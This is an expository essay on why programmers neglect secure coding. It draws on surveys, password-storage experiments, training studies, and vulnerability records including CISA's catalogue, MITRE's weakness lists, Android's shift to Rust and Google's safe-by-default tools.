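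Programmers with little support were the least likely to have security tools, although Ryan had expected them to rely on tools in place of expert colleagues. Security tools were available to 48% of all respondents, but only to 32% of those on teams in organisations with fewer than 50 staff, 31% of those who worked alone inside an organisation, and 29% of freelancers. Only one of the 23 freelancers used outside specialists to find security problems, and none used break-in testing tools. A sample of 23 is too small for a reliable percentage, but the 234 programmers in small organisations were also less likely to have security tools than respondents overall.

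Small organisations did better than the others in one respect. About 71% of their programmers said that the team could change its code quickly during an attack, compared with 62% of all respondents. Ryan suggests this is because they have fewer people to ask for permission. One self-described lone coder suspected that their code was more secure than many companies' code. That could well be true, because the CA score measures an organisation's practices, and a careful individual can write secure code without them.

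### Whether the activities make software safer

None of these figures measures the security of the software. According to eWeek, nobody knows the precise relationship between a good BSIMM result and fewer breaches. Ryan describes an attempt by Charles Weir and others to test directly whether security practices are linked to safer software. They surveyed 335 Android programmers about their security practices, downloaded a free app from each, and scanned the apps for three kinds of security problem. The apps of programmers who reported using security practices were no safer than the rest. Programmers with access to security experts had more mistakes in their cryptography, the code that scrambles data to keep it secret. The researchers suspected that their scanning tools had skewed the result. Also, an app that uses no cryptography cannot contain cryptographic mistakes.

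Some evidence points the other way. Weir and colleagues cite a study of 2,386 American healthcare organisations by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, in which those that invested in security before an incident had fewer failures than those that invested afterwards. But that study concerns security spending in general and offers little evidence about how programmers write code. The BSIMM's rise after 2015 does not establish an equal improvement in the safety of software.

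### Why earlier surveys do not form a trend

It is hard to extend the series backwards with older surveys because their questions differ. Witschey and colleagues (2015) asked what people used, and about two thirds of the company programmers never or almost never used security tools. Ryan asked what was available, and a third of respondents said that their workplace had no such tools, while another 19% did not know. The difference between these results is therefore not good evidence of rapid progress.

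Such mismatches are common. Ryan cites a review of 324 ways of measuring software security, which found that nobody but their inventors had tested 85% of them. The quality of respondents also varies. In one study that recruited through a commercial survey company, 96 of 129 supposed programmers failed a programming test. Combining that kind of sample with Ryan's volunteers would not show change over time. The CA score could eventually solve the problem if other researchers ask similar groups the same questions.

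The older surveys are more useful for explaining why programmers neglect security. Hala Assal and Sonia Chiasson surveyed 123 North American programmers for a paper published in 2019. According to Ryan and colleagues, the strongest deterrents to secure coding in that survey were the belief that it was irrelevant and a workplace with competing priorities and no plan for security.

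## Education and instruction: training data and experiments on programmers

Most programmers have had little or no teaching in secure coding, yet nearly all can recognise the common attacks. In experiments, programmers who would otherwise leave passwords unprotected do much better when asked to make their code secure. But the same experiments also revealed a good deal of ignorance, which suggests that a request alone is not enough.

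### How many programmers receive training

*Training Developers to Code Securely* (Ryan, Roedig and Stol, 2024) reports that even highly reputable universities teach little secure coding. It cites a 2020 study by Almansoori and colleagues, which found that lecturers routinely used insecure functions in their example code. Students who copy these examples learn to write vulnerable code. Many teachers want to update their material but lack the time.

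Employers do not make up for this. In Ryan's survey of 962 programmers, only 39.6% said they had ever been offered training relevant to software security or privacy where they worked. Of the 381 who said yes, only 220 described training in secure coding, which is 23% of the whole sample. Another 67 described training about privacy or general computer security, such as how to spot a fraudulent email, and 75 left the description blank. Even if all 75 had been offered secure-coding training, the share would be only 31%.

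Programmers who are offered training also don't necessarily learn from it. At least five people did not or could not attend, one of them because of project deadlines. Another described reading a document that said the company was focused on security, then signing to confirm they had read it. Only 36 respondents described training that was both relevant to their work and at least monthly, although many answers were too short to tell.

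Basic knowledge of secure coding has spread much further than training in it. Nearly all the respondents in organisations passed the survey's two simple knowledge questions, and many of them must have learned the answers without their employer's help. They rated their own knowledge modestly. Ryan and colleagues found that 65% had a lot or a great deal of interest in secure development, but only 22% claimed that much knowledge of it.

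For *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 professional programmers about where they had learned what they knew. Most had received compulsory training when they started their job, but it usually covered passwords and phishing, and only three recalled any on software security. They also learned from colleagues, web searches and code review, and preferred this because it fitted into their ordinary work. One said reviewers would come to her cubicle and draw her mistake on a board. Another had learned everything he knew about software security from his colleagues. Rogers would expect a practice to spread this way, but a team can pass on only what its members already know.

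### Asking for secure passwords

A website that keeps its users' passwords as plain text exposes all of them to anyone who steals the database. A careful programmer stores only the output of a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the program hashes what they typed and compares the results. The program should also add a random string, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password get different results. The best hash functions for passwords are deliberately slow, so that a thief would need a long time to test millions of guesses.

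In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about the usability of some Java programming tools, and did not mention security.

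Fifteen of the 28 students who stored the passwords insecurely said that they would have done better for a real employer. To find out whether this was an excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had just lost its programmer. They hired 43 freelancers, for €100 or €200 each, to finish a site for sharing sports photographs. (In a trial run with the original task, a freelancer had assumed that he was doing somebody's homework.)

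| Result | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
|---|---|---|
| Students who tried to store passwords securely | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Students who succeeded | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers whose first version was secure | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |

The freelancer figures exclude one person who suspected the job was part of a study. The rest apparently believed that real people would use their code, yet most of those who weren't asked for security still left it out. The students' excuse, that they would have added security for real users, was therefore mostly wrong.

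*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) describes a further round with 36 company programmers. They stored passwords more securely than the students did, but asking for security again made a significant difference. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI tool can't make it any worse* that asking for security still helped once programmers had AI assistants.

Asking programmers for a secure solution multiplied the odds of getting one by up to thirty, which does not mean that a secure solution became thirty times likelier. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and they rise faster than the share of successes. Among the freelancers, asking multiplied the odds by about 6.6, while the share with a secure first version roughly tripled, from 19% to 62%. It is safe to say that the effect is large, but the groups were too small to show how large. For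 example, asking multiplied the odds that a student would at least try to write a secure solution by 19, but the plausible range runs from 3 to 220.

The student experiment also tested whether a better tool could replace a request for security. Half of each group used Spring, a framework that includes secure password storage, but only if the programmer chooses to use it. The others used JSF, which left them to write the protection themselves. Strikingly, none of the ten students who used Spring without being asked for security stored the passwords securely. Of the students who were asked, seven of ten succeeded with Spring and five of ten with JSF. All seven Spring solutions scored 6 out of 7 for quality, while the JSF scores ranged from 2 to 6. The differences between the frameworks are small enough that they could be due to chance.

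The researchers mistakenly sent the first 17 freelancers code that already loaded two of Java's security packages. None of the freelancers in that batch who had received no request acted on this hint.

### Documentation, libraries and warnings

All the students who succeeded had copied code from the web, so the quality of what programmers find there matters a great deal. *Studying Secure Coding in the Laboratory* (Ryan, Stol and Roedig, 2023) reviews 16 experiments on secure coding, several of which varied the programmers' information or tools.

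In 2016 Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 54 students and professionals four security-related tasks in an unfinished Android app. Some could use only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, some only books, and some only Google's official documentation, and the rest could use anything. According to Assal and colleagues' summary, people who relied on Stack Overflow wrote code that was more likely to work but less secure than the code written by people who used the documentation or books. An app that works looks finished, so a programmer under time pressure has good reason to choose the less secure source.

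A year later Acar and colleagues asked 256 Python programmers to complete short encryption tasks with one of five libraries. Simple libraries helped, but programmers also needed documentation with plenty of examples. With most of the libraries, fewer than 80% of the solutions were secure. More worryingly, Naiakshina and colleagues report that in 20% of the working solutions from the same experiment, the programmer wrongly believed that the code was secure. Asking these programmers to write secure code would not have helped, since they thought they already had.

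A tool can correct a mistake like this when the programmer makes it. Peter Gorski and colleagues altered PyCrypto, a Python encryption library, to display a warning and advice when someone used it insecurely. They tested it with 53 programmers, some of whom used the ordinary version. Of those who received the advice, a few dozen people at most, 73% fixed their code. Because these programmers received both a prompt to write secure code and instructions for doing so, the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

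Asking programmers to focus on security also helps them find flaws in other people's code, so the effect of asking is not limited to passwords. In a 2022 experiment by Larissa Braz and colleagues, 150 programmers reviewed code, and some were told to concentrate on security. Assal and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a simple prompt can help reviewers detect more vulnerabilities.

### What a request cannot supply

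The freelancers' results suggest that programmers lacked more than a request for security. When 18 of them submitted plain-text passwords, the researchers asked for secure storage, and 12 then provided it. The median time for all 18 to respond was about three hours. Counting these follow-ups, 36 of the 43 freelancers received a request for security at some point. Eleven of the 36 never produced a secure version, and only nine scored 6 out of 7, the highest mark that anyone reached.

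The researchers also set a low standard for success, counting any use of a hash function as secure, even the long-outdated MD5. One freelancer called the request "a piece of cake" and took ten minutes to add unsalted MD5.

Many freelancers had misunderstood the problem. Eight used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and one of them thought the result would be very hard to decrypt. Six used ordinary encryption, which a thief who finds the key can reverse, and most of those built the key from the website's name. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found the same overconfidence among 138 people recruited online, who wrote a snippet of code or an outline for storing a password. Those who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice.

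About half of the students' explanations come down to a lack of knowledge. Of the 20 who were not asked to store passwords securely, eight said they had not known that hashing and salting were important, and two more believed the passwords were secure although they had done nothing to protect them. Another eight did not claim ignorance. They said that security was not part of the task or that getting the site to work mattered more, or they gave no reason for leaving it out. The last two had tried to add security and given up. Some students may have pretended to know more than they did, and others may have claimed ignorance to avoid explaining themselves.

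Asking programmers for security strongly affects whether they try to provide it. How well they then do depends on what they know or can look up, and people with a false belief about security have no reason to look anything up. The inference that programmers need a request more than they need knowledge is therefore only partly right.

### Whether programmers have a reason

It is harder to test whether programmers also lack a reason to write secure code. The freelancer study tried the obvious incentive, money, by offering some people twice as much as others. Half of the better-paid freelancers sent a secure first version, compared with six of 20 at the lower rate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The fee had a clearer effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted it for €100 and 14 of 20 for €200. One freelancer who had left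 security out asked for another €20 to add it. These freelancers seem to have thought of security as an extra that the client should order and pay for, and several said so.

Employees told Assal and colleagues about similar incentives. One said that people would blame him less for a bad security decision than for a bug that stopped a feature working, so he gave security a lower priority. He also doubted that anyone would bother to attack a small company. Hernan Palombo and colleagues worked alongside a team of programmers. They found people willing to leave known vulnerabilities in place because fixing them would have meant more calls from customers, so more knowledge would not have changed what those programmers did.

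Sometimes, though, knowledge motivates programmers. One interviewee said that he changed his focus after he realised how catastrophic a simple oversight could be. Others took security more seriously when they saw colleagues spend time on it. Assal and colleagues conclude that knowledge and motivation are closely linked, and that programmers do better when they care about security themselves than when they fear an auditor or want a promotion. The interviews support the first conclusion well. The second relies heavily on a general theory of motivation, because the researchers interviewed 13 people and did not measure the security of their code.

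### Limits of short tasks

Password storage suits an experiment because experts agree on the right answer and can mark each attempt against it. Most programming has no such clear standard. A large product has many places where a mistake could let an attacker in, and no manager can ask for each of them to be secure. A general request to "write secure code" would probably achieve less than a request to "store the passwords securely", because it doesn't specify where the danger is.

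The experiments also lacked most of a programmer's usual working conditions. The freelancers had a client but no team, code reviewer or security specialist who might have caught a plain-text password, so the results may make programmers look worse than they are in practice. But a participant with a single task and plenty of time has fewer distractions than an employee with a deadline.

A task that lasts a day or a week also cannot show whether the effect of a request persists. A programmer who stores passwords securely for a client who asks might not do so for the next client who doesn't. Most of the Bonn students who had not been asked for secure storage said that they would think more about security in future, but the researchers did not follow up with them.

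### The dispute over training

Ryan and colleagues think academics have gradually reached a mistaken consensus that secure-coding training does not make code more secure. They found no studies whose main purpose was to test the link. The consensus rests on studies that measured training while investigating something else.

Much of the evidence on security training goes back to a contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It, in which teams wrote programs to a specification and then attacked each other's work. Some contestants had taken a related online course. The original 2016 paper reported that the course had a fairly large effect, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.086, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Two 2020 papers using the contest data reported no significant effect, and one concluded that security training had at most a small impact. A later literature review cited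 that paper and asked why education was not working.

Ryan and colleagues point out that failing to prove an effect does not prove there is none. Contestants who skipped the online course may have learned secure coding elsewhere, which would make the course look less useful than it was. One course also poorly represents training in general, which ranges from a yearly video to a week with an instructor.

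The other evidence is no clearer. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniela Oliveira and colleagues. According to the text, programmers who had taken security classes scored better, but one table gives a correlation of −0.313, which suggests that they scored slightly worse. Naiakshina and colleagues give conflicting accounts of a study of 307 programmers by Acar and colleagues. They write in one passage that a background in security made no difference to the results, and in another that security courses had a significant effect.

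Ryan and colleagues' own students had taken between none and four security courses. Those courses showed no significant link with secure password storage, but the sample was so small that the true effect could be anything from a 70% cut in the odds of success to a sevenfold increase. Studies this imprecise cannot support a consensus in either direction. Their strongest positive argument is the lead author's long experience as a programmer, which is not much better evidence.

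Diffusion theory and economics both predict that training will change what programmers know more than what they do unprompted. The Bonn students provide a rough test. At least half of the 40 had taken a security course, and the researchers assigned students to groups at random, so the 20 who were not asked to store passwords securely almost certainly included some who had taken one. None of the 20 stored the passwords securely. This fits the prediction, although a security course need not cover password storage. A proper test would train a random half of a large group and, some months later, give everyone a task that did not mention security.

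Until somebody does that, a handful of case studies are the best guide to what makes training work. Andreas Poller and colleagues followed a company that brought in security consultants for a single round of testing and training, and saw the momentum fade. Anwesh Tuladhar and colleagues observed another company, where programmers at first struggled to apply their formal training to their daily work but improved later as they discussed security every day and learned on the job. Neither study had a comparison group, but together they suggest that a course achieves little unless colleagues keep bringing the subject up.

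Glenn Wurster and Paul van Oorschot argued in 2008 that the field should build and enforce technical solutions instead of assuming that programmers can learn to do the right thing. Ryan and colleagues accept that such solutions are important but reply that programmers still have to understand the security of the tools they use. Respondents to their survey used 73 programming languages and 128 other tools, each with its own pitfalls. The students who used Spring illustrate both arguments. Its secure option produced good results for those who chose it, but they had to think of security first.

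## Tools and defaults: what vulnerability records show

The students who used Spring had secure password storage at hand and did not think to switch it on. Some tools go further and make the insecure choice difficult or impossible. Public vulnerability records can help show whether such tools work in real products. Across the industry, the same few mistakes appear in the records year after year, but in a few places where somebody changed the tools, a class of mistake has become rare.

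### Old mistakes that attackers still exploit

Since 2021 CISA has kept a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and in August 2026 it published a review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025. According to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), 41.5% of the catalogue's entries involve what MITRE calls stubborn weaknesses. CISA also found that three of today's ten most common weakness classes would have counted as unforgivable under Christey's 2007 test.

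The two findings are easy to mix up. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, applied the 41.5% figure to the "unforgivable" flaws. A stubborn weakness keeps appearing on MITRE's yearly list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, while an unforgivable flaw is one the programmer had no excuse for making.

MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) names 15 weaknesses that were on every list from 2019 to 2023. One is SQL injection. Another is cross-site scripting, in which a website shows a visitor text that someone else typed, and the visitor's browser runs a program contained in it. Several others are memory errors, including the out-of-bounds write, which causes most buffer overflows.

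It sounds damning that such a small group accounts for 41.5% of exploited vulnerabilities, but the result partly follows from how MITRE compiles the list. MITRE (2019) ranks weaknesses with a formula that amounts to this:

```
score = 100 × frequency × severity
```

Frequency is the number of vulnerabilities that come from the weakness, and severity is their average danger rating. MITRE rescales each so that the lowest value in the data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A weakness therefore gets onto the list largely by being common, so we would expect the listed weaknesses to account for a large share of any catalogue. The rescaling also means that the list compares weaknesses only with each other, so the ranking would stay the same if every type of mistake became half as common.

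The "unforgivable" figure comes from CISA applying Christey's test to entire weakness classes, whereas Christey listed particular attacks. SQL injection counted in its crudest form, when an attacker typed a quotation mark into a login box or similar field, and buffer overflow counted when a long string of the letter A was enough to trigger it. A subtler attack that got past some existing protection might have been forgivable. CISA's finding therefore shows that programmers still make these types of mistake, but the mistakes may be less crude than they were in 2007.

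Many of the flaws in CISA's catalogue are also old. The agency added 245 entries in 2025, of which 94 had been public since 2024 or earlier (SecurityWeek, 2026). Customers who fail to install updates are partly to blame for these. *Tips to Address Software Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) lists poor patching and the use of unsupported products among the review's main causes of break-ins. The 41.5% is therefore a poor measure of the code programmers write today.

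Still, Joe Jarzombek (2025), in *Four of those 'continuing to appear' CWEs contributed to 36 CVEs*, points out that five weaknesses on the 2025 list were already on the first one, in 2009, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. MITRE describes the persistent weaknesses as the most challenging that exist and recommends more focused training. "Challenging" seems the wrong word for SQL injection, because the remedy is simple and the hard part is getting everybody to use it.

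The most reported weaknesses are also not the ones attackers exploit most. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applied the same formula to 182 exploited vulnerabilities. Cross-site scripting, first among reported weaknesses, came tenth, and SQL injection, which was second, was not in the top ten. Command injection, which is similar to SQL injection but sends the attacker's text to the operating system instead of a database, came first, followed by two kinds of memory error. MITRE suggests that some weaknesses rank high in the ordinary list because scanning tools find them easily. It also warns that some attacks are hard to detect, which would make them look rarer than they are.

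### Android's new code

The best-documented decline in a class of software weakness comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory errors caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. Google (2024) put the share at 24% five years later, and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reported that it had dropped below 20% for the first time.

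A share can fall because other flaws become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. Android had 223 memory safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google estimated 36 for 2024, projecting from a count of 27 by September, which would be a fall of 84% from 2019.

A general drop in the effort to find flaws cannot explain the decline in memory errors, because researchers found more vulnerabilities of other kinds over the same period. Android had about 70 of these in 2019, when the 223 memory errors made up 76% of the total, and about 114 in 2024, when the 36 memory errors made up 24%. Google does acknowledge that its work to make the old code safer may have contributed to the decline.

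Android uses Rust, a memory-safe language, in place of C and C++ for the parts of the system closest to the hardware. Google (2022) reported that nobody had yet found a memory safety vulnerability in Android's Rust code. By late 2025 Android had about five million lines of Rust and one near miss, a buffer overflow that the team fixed before release. Counting that near miss, Vander Stoep calculates that Android's Rust has 0.2 memory safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++, and describes the difference as more than a thousandfold.

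An estimate from a single event is very uncertain. By the usual statistical rule for rare events, the true rate in Rust could be five or six times higher, which would still be about 900 times lower than the rate in C and C++. A more serious problem is that the two kinds of code differ. Researchers have had many years to find flaws in the C and C++, and the historical figure comes from components such as media software, while much of the Rust is new. The exact ratio is doubtful, but only an enormous bias could explain a difference this large.

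### Why the old code can stay

Android's experience suggests that software makers can get most of the benefit of memory-safe languages without rewriting large products, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code.

Google explains this with a simple model. People find and fix flaws at a steady rate, so the number left in a piece of code shrinks exponentially as it ages. With the average lifetime of 2.5 years that Google assumes, the formula is:

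```
flaws left after t years = flaws at the start × e^(-t / 2.5)
```

After one year, 67% of the flaws remain, and after five years about 14%. New code therefore has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Google also gives a more cautious figure of 3.4 times, based on the longer lifetimes that Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in open-source software in 2022. On either figure, a team that rewrites its oldest code first is working on the code with the fewest flaws per line. If it changes how it writes new code instead, it cuts off the main source of flaws, and ordinary maintenance gradually reduces the number of existing ones.

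Google also ran a simulation in which a product doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch its new code to a memory-safe language. By the end, the product had more unsafe code than at the start but far fewer memory safety vulnerabilities. That result depends mostly on the simulation's assumptions, but memory safety vulnerabilities in Android fell even faster than in the simulation.

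Code becomes safer with age only if somebody finds its flaws, and this is the model's weak point. The buffer overflow in X, the Unix windowing software, lasted 23 years because nobody had found it. Flaws may last much longer in a neglected product than in Android, which well-paid researchers examine constantly. AI tools can now search old code cheaply, and they may reveal more flaws than anyone thought it had.

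Official advice has moved in the same direction as Google. January 2025 guidance on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, recommends that software makers use memory-safe languages for new product lines. For existing products, it recommends only a published plan that starts with the most important components.

Android also shows roughly how long the switch takes when a large company is committed to it. Google's programmers were still adding far more C++ than Rust in 2022, and Rust's net growth did not overtake C++'s until 2025, and then only slightly. The number of vulnerabilities had fallen a long way by then, partly because programmers also wrote new code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too.

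Google says it made the change because memory errors were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. This fits the economic account of secure coding, since Google pays to find and patch the flaws in Android. Google later found a benefit that programmers could see for themselves. It rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ ones, and Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review. Many of the same people write both languages, although they may have chosen easier projects for Rust. Rogers's theory predicts that a visible advantage like this will speed up adoption. The advantage cannot explain why Google started, because nobody had measured it in 2019.

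### Queries that will not compile

Google has used a similar approach against SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Christoph Kern, a security engineer there, described it in *Securing the Tangled Web* (2014). Ordinary database libraries accept any piece of text as a query, whether it is safe or not. Google's accept only text that the programmer typed into the source code, and values from users have to go in separately:

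```
run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", name)           accepted
run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")    rejected
```

The rejection comes from the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. It treats text written in the source code as one type of data and text from anywhere else as another, and the library accepts only the first. A programmer who joins strings in the old way gets an error message instead of a working program.

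Web pages are more complicated because text that is safe in one part of a page, such as a heading, can be dangerous in another, such as a link. Kern's solution was a template system that works out where each value will appear and neutralises dangerous characters accordingly. If an application has a good reason to display text that the system would normally alter, a programmer can request an exception, which the security team must approve. Reviewers then check a few exceptions instead of every line that produces output.

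Google (2024) describes this approach as remarkably successful at eliminating cross-site scripting. Google is judging its own work, but the claim is credible because unsafe code can reach users only if somebody approves it or the library itself has a bug.

Unlike Spring, Google's libraries make the safe method the only one that works. They also protect against overconfidence, because a programmer who wrongly believes that their query is safe still gets an error.

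### Warnings that programmers act on

Static analysis automatically checks code without running it. It is weaker than a library that rejects unsafe code, because it can be wrong and programmers can usually ignore its warnings. Its usefulness depends heavily on when those warnings appear.

Google learned this from a series of failures. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), by Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues, describes the company's attempts to use FindBugs, a free checker for Java. At first Google displayed the warnings on a separate web page, which programmers rarely looked at. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing nearly 4,000 of them. They filed bug reports for 44% of those they reviewed but fixed only 16%. Many of the rest were real mistakes, but fixing them did not seem worth changing code that already worked.

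Google then built Tricorder, which posts warnings as comments during code review, when the author is still working on the code and a colleague is about to read it. The reviewer can press a button to ask for a fix, and the author can often apply one with a click. The team aims for checks that programmers find useful at least 90% of the time. Static analysis became a normal part of work at Google in this form.

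Facebook had a cleaner comparison because it used the same tool in both ways. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) reports that programmers fixed almost none of the bugs when they received them as a list from an overnight run, but fixed more than 70% when the tool reported the same kinds of bugs during code review. The code was no worse and the programmers knew no more than before, so timing seems to explain nearly all of the difference.

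Early warnings may simply catch more important bugs, and Sadowski and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Google's programmers considered 74% of the problems flagged by the compiler to be real, but only 21% of those found in code already in use. By that stage, testing and users' complaints have exposed many of the bugs that stop a product working. But a security flaw can survive years of ordinary use without causing trouble, so the explanation applies less well to security. Most of the warnings at both companies were about ordinary bugs, so they are limited evidence about secure coding.

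### Encrypted web traffic

Encryption prevents people on the same network from reading or changing what passes between a browser and a website. Netscape added it to its browser in the mid-1990s, but for many years most sites used it only for sensitive pages such as payment forms. A site needed a certificate, a small file that proves its identity to browsers. Certificates usually cost money, and somebody had to install each one and remember to renew it. Gmail was an early exception among large services and began encrypting everything by default in January 2010.

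In December 2015 a non-profit called Let's Encrypt began to offer free certificates to the public, with software that installs and renews them automatically. Browser makers also pressed websites to encrypt their pages. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to display "Not secure" on unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Google's *HTTPS by default* (2025) estimates that the encrypted share of pages loaded in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020.

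Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 had also made people more worried about surveillance, and from 2014 Google's search engine slightly favoured encrypted sites. No one can say how much each change contributed, but website encryption, which had been available for two decades, spread unusually fast. Few of the people who ran websites had to learn any cryptography, because a hosting company could switch on encryption for thousands of customers at once.

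The browser label also dealt with the used-car problem that Anderson and Moore describe, because it made this one feature visible to everybody and made its absence embarrassing. Browsers could not do the same for parameterised queries, because they cannot detect how a site builds its database queries.

### Four adoption lags

| Practice | Fix available | First large adopter | Present level of use | What moved it |
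|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages for low-level code | 2015, first stable version of Rust | Android, from about 2019 | More than half of critical open-source projects still used unsafe languages in 2024 | Rising cost of patching, and a rule for new code only |
| Libraries that reject unsafe queries and web output | 2004 for prepared statements in MySQL | Google, by 2014 | No industry-wide figure; SQL injection was the second-ranked weakness in 2025 | A company that controlled its own libraries |
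| Static analysis during code review | Late 1970s for the first widely used checker for C | Google, by 2015 | Automated tools help to review code in 59% of workplaces in Ryan's survey and 72% of BSIMM assessments | Warnings that appear while the author is still working |
| Encryption of whole websites | Mid-1990s | Gmail, 2010 | 95–99% of pages loaded in Chrome | Free automatic certificates and browser warnings |

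The figure for open-source projects comes from a report by the FBI and CISA that Cybersecurity Dive summarised. The figures in the fourth column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the practices. The survey and the BSIMM also covered automated tools in general, which may run outside review.

The starting dates are debatable as well. Memory-safe languages existed decades before Rust, but they were too slow or gave too little control for the core of an operating system. Android took about four years to adopt a suitable fix if we count from Rust, which is quick, but 23 if we count from the 1996 *Phrack* guide to buffer overflows. The starting date for static analysis is similarly open to debate, because early checkers produced so many false alarms that the usable version is arguably much younger than the idea. In both cases, much of what looks like a slow norm was a wait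 for a better tool, but that does not explain the persistence of SQL injection after 2004.

Google was the first large adopter in three of the four cases, and the fourth, Android, is a Google product. The company may not be typical, because it employs many security specialists, builds much of its own software and can change the tools of all its programmers at once. It also publishes a great deal about its successes, so similar efforts elsewhere, including failed ones, may be missing from the record.

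### What the counts leave out

The number of vulnerabilities found depends on how hard people look for them. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) and *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) show an eightfold jump from one month to the next. Android's programmers cannot have become that much more careless in a month. Monthly figures also depend on when researchers report flaws and when makers release the fixes, so a single month's count is useless as a measure of secure coding.

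AI has made the problem worse. The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026) record concern that AI tools are increasing the number of reported vulnerabilities and changing how people process them. Geller's *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (2026) reports that CISA stopped publishing its weekly list of new vulnerabilities in September 2026, amid what it calls an "AI-fueled avalanche of bug reports". CISA intended its August review partly as a baseline from before these AI tools became widespread.

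Official vulnerability totals differ. *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) gives CISA's total for fiscal year 2025 as 30,517, while MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) used 39,080 vulnerabilities for its 2025 list.

Lists of exploited vulnerabilities have the same weakness. Gale, who works for a company that sells protection against such attacks, notes that the security firm VulnCheck found 884 vulnerabilities with signs of exploitation in 2025, more than three times as many as CISA added to its list. CISA added 187 in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted another 324 by 27 November 2026. The increase could reflect more attacks, better detection or a change in how CISA chooses entries.

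The amount of code has also grown. The 2019 Top 25 drew on about 25,000 vulnerabilities from two years, or 12,500 a year, and the 2025 list drew on 39,080, roughly three times that annual figure. The NCSC cites research which found that the code in a typical system doubles every 3.5 years. At that rate, it would have quadrupled in the roughly seven years between the two datasets, and reported vulnerabilities per line would have fallen slightly. This estimate is much too rough to show that programmers improved, but it does show that the count can rise even if code gets better.

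Direct measurements of error rates are not much help. The NCSC concludes that the number of defects per thousand lines has stayed constant for twenty years, but its figures rise from 0.5 in 1986 and 2004 to 0.76 in 2014 and 1 in 2019. These figures come from different sources and products, and they cover all defects, most of which have nothing to do with security.

Changes in labelling can look like changes in safety, and they probably explain most of the apparent progress on one general category of memory errors. In 2023 MITRE called it encouraging that this category had fallen from first place to seventeenth on its list since 2019. But the out-of-bounds write, a more specific name for one of the same errors, ranked first in 2023. The general category dropped off the 2025 list, which MITRE attributes mainly to more precise labels and a new way of counting.

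These objections apply less to Android's record than to the industry-wide lists. The record follows one product, whose memory errors fell while its code kept growing. In 2023 researchers reported unusually many vulnerabilities, and memory errors rose slightly in number but still fell as a share of the total. The share depends less than the count on how hard people look for flaws, provided they look about equally hard for each kind.

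### Safe tools that nobody used

Several of the tools in this record had little effect for years after they became available, which weakens the case that defaults beat persuasion. MySQL had prepared statements from 2004, but programmers kept building queries by joining strings. The free checker that could have found the overflow in X had existed for five years before anyone noticed the bug. Google built tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. Although the company had good reason to encourage their use, it found that teams needed constant pressure to run them and fix the bugs that turned up, and coverage stayed low as a result.

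In all these cases, somebody had to decide to use the tool and then keep using it. The successful tools worked by default. Rust applies its memory checks automatically, except in code that programmers mark as unsafe, which is about 4% of Android's Rust. Warnings in code review appear in front of the author, who would have to make an effort to avoid them. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim, that the benefits of a safe tool spread quickly once people no longer have to choose it.

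Cross-site scripting is the hardest case for even this claim. Django, a popular Python web framework, has neutralised dangerous characters by default since 2008, and several other frameworks do the same. Yet cross-site scripting still tops MITRE's list, and the number of reports attributed to it rose by more than 3,000 in the 2025 data. One explanation is that a framework's default protects only the sites built with it. PHP, the language used for a large share of websites and their add-ons, prints text unchanged unless the programmer specifies otherwise. Programmers can also switch off a framework's protection, and easy-to-find flaws attract more reports. Without figures for each framework, it is hard to know how many of the reports come from sites that had a safe default.

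The records also suggest that whether an organisation sets out to remove a weakness class matters more than how much effort the fix takes. If effort were the main obstacle, SQL injection should have declined well before memory errors, because it is much easier to fix. Google worked on both, and memory errors in Android fell by more than four fifths. Across the rest of the industry, both weaknesses persist, and reports of SQL injection rose by almost 1,000 in the 2025 data. Google is only one company, however, so the sample is small.

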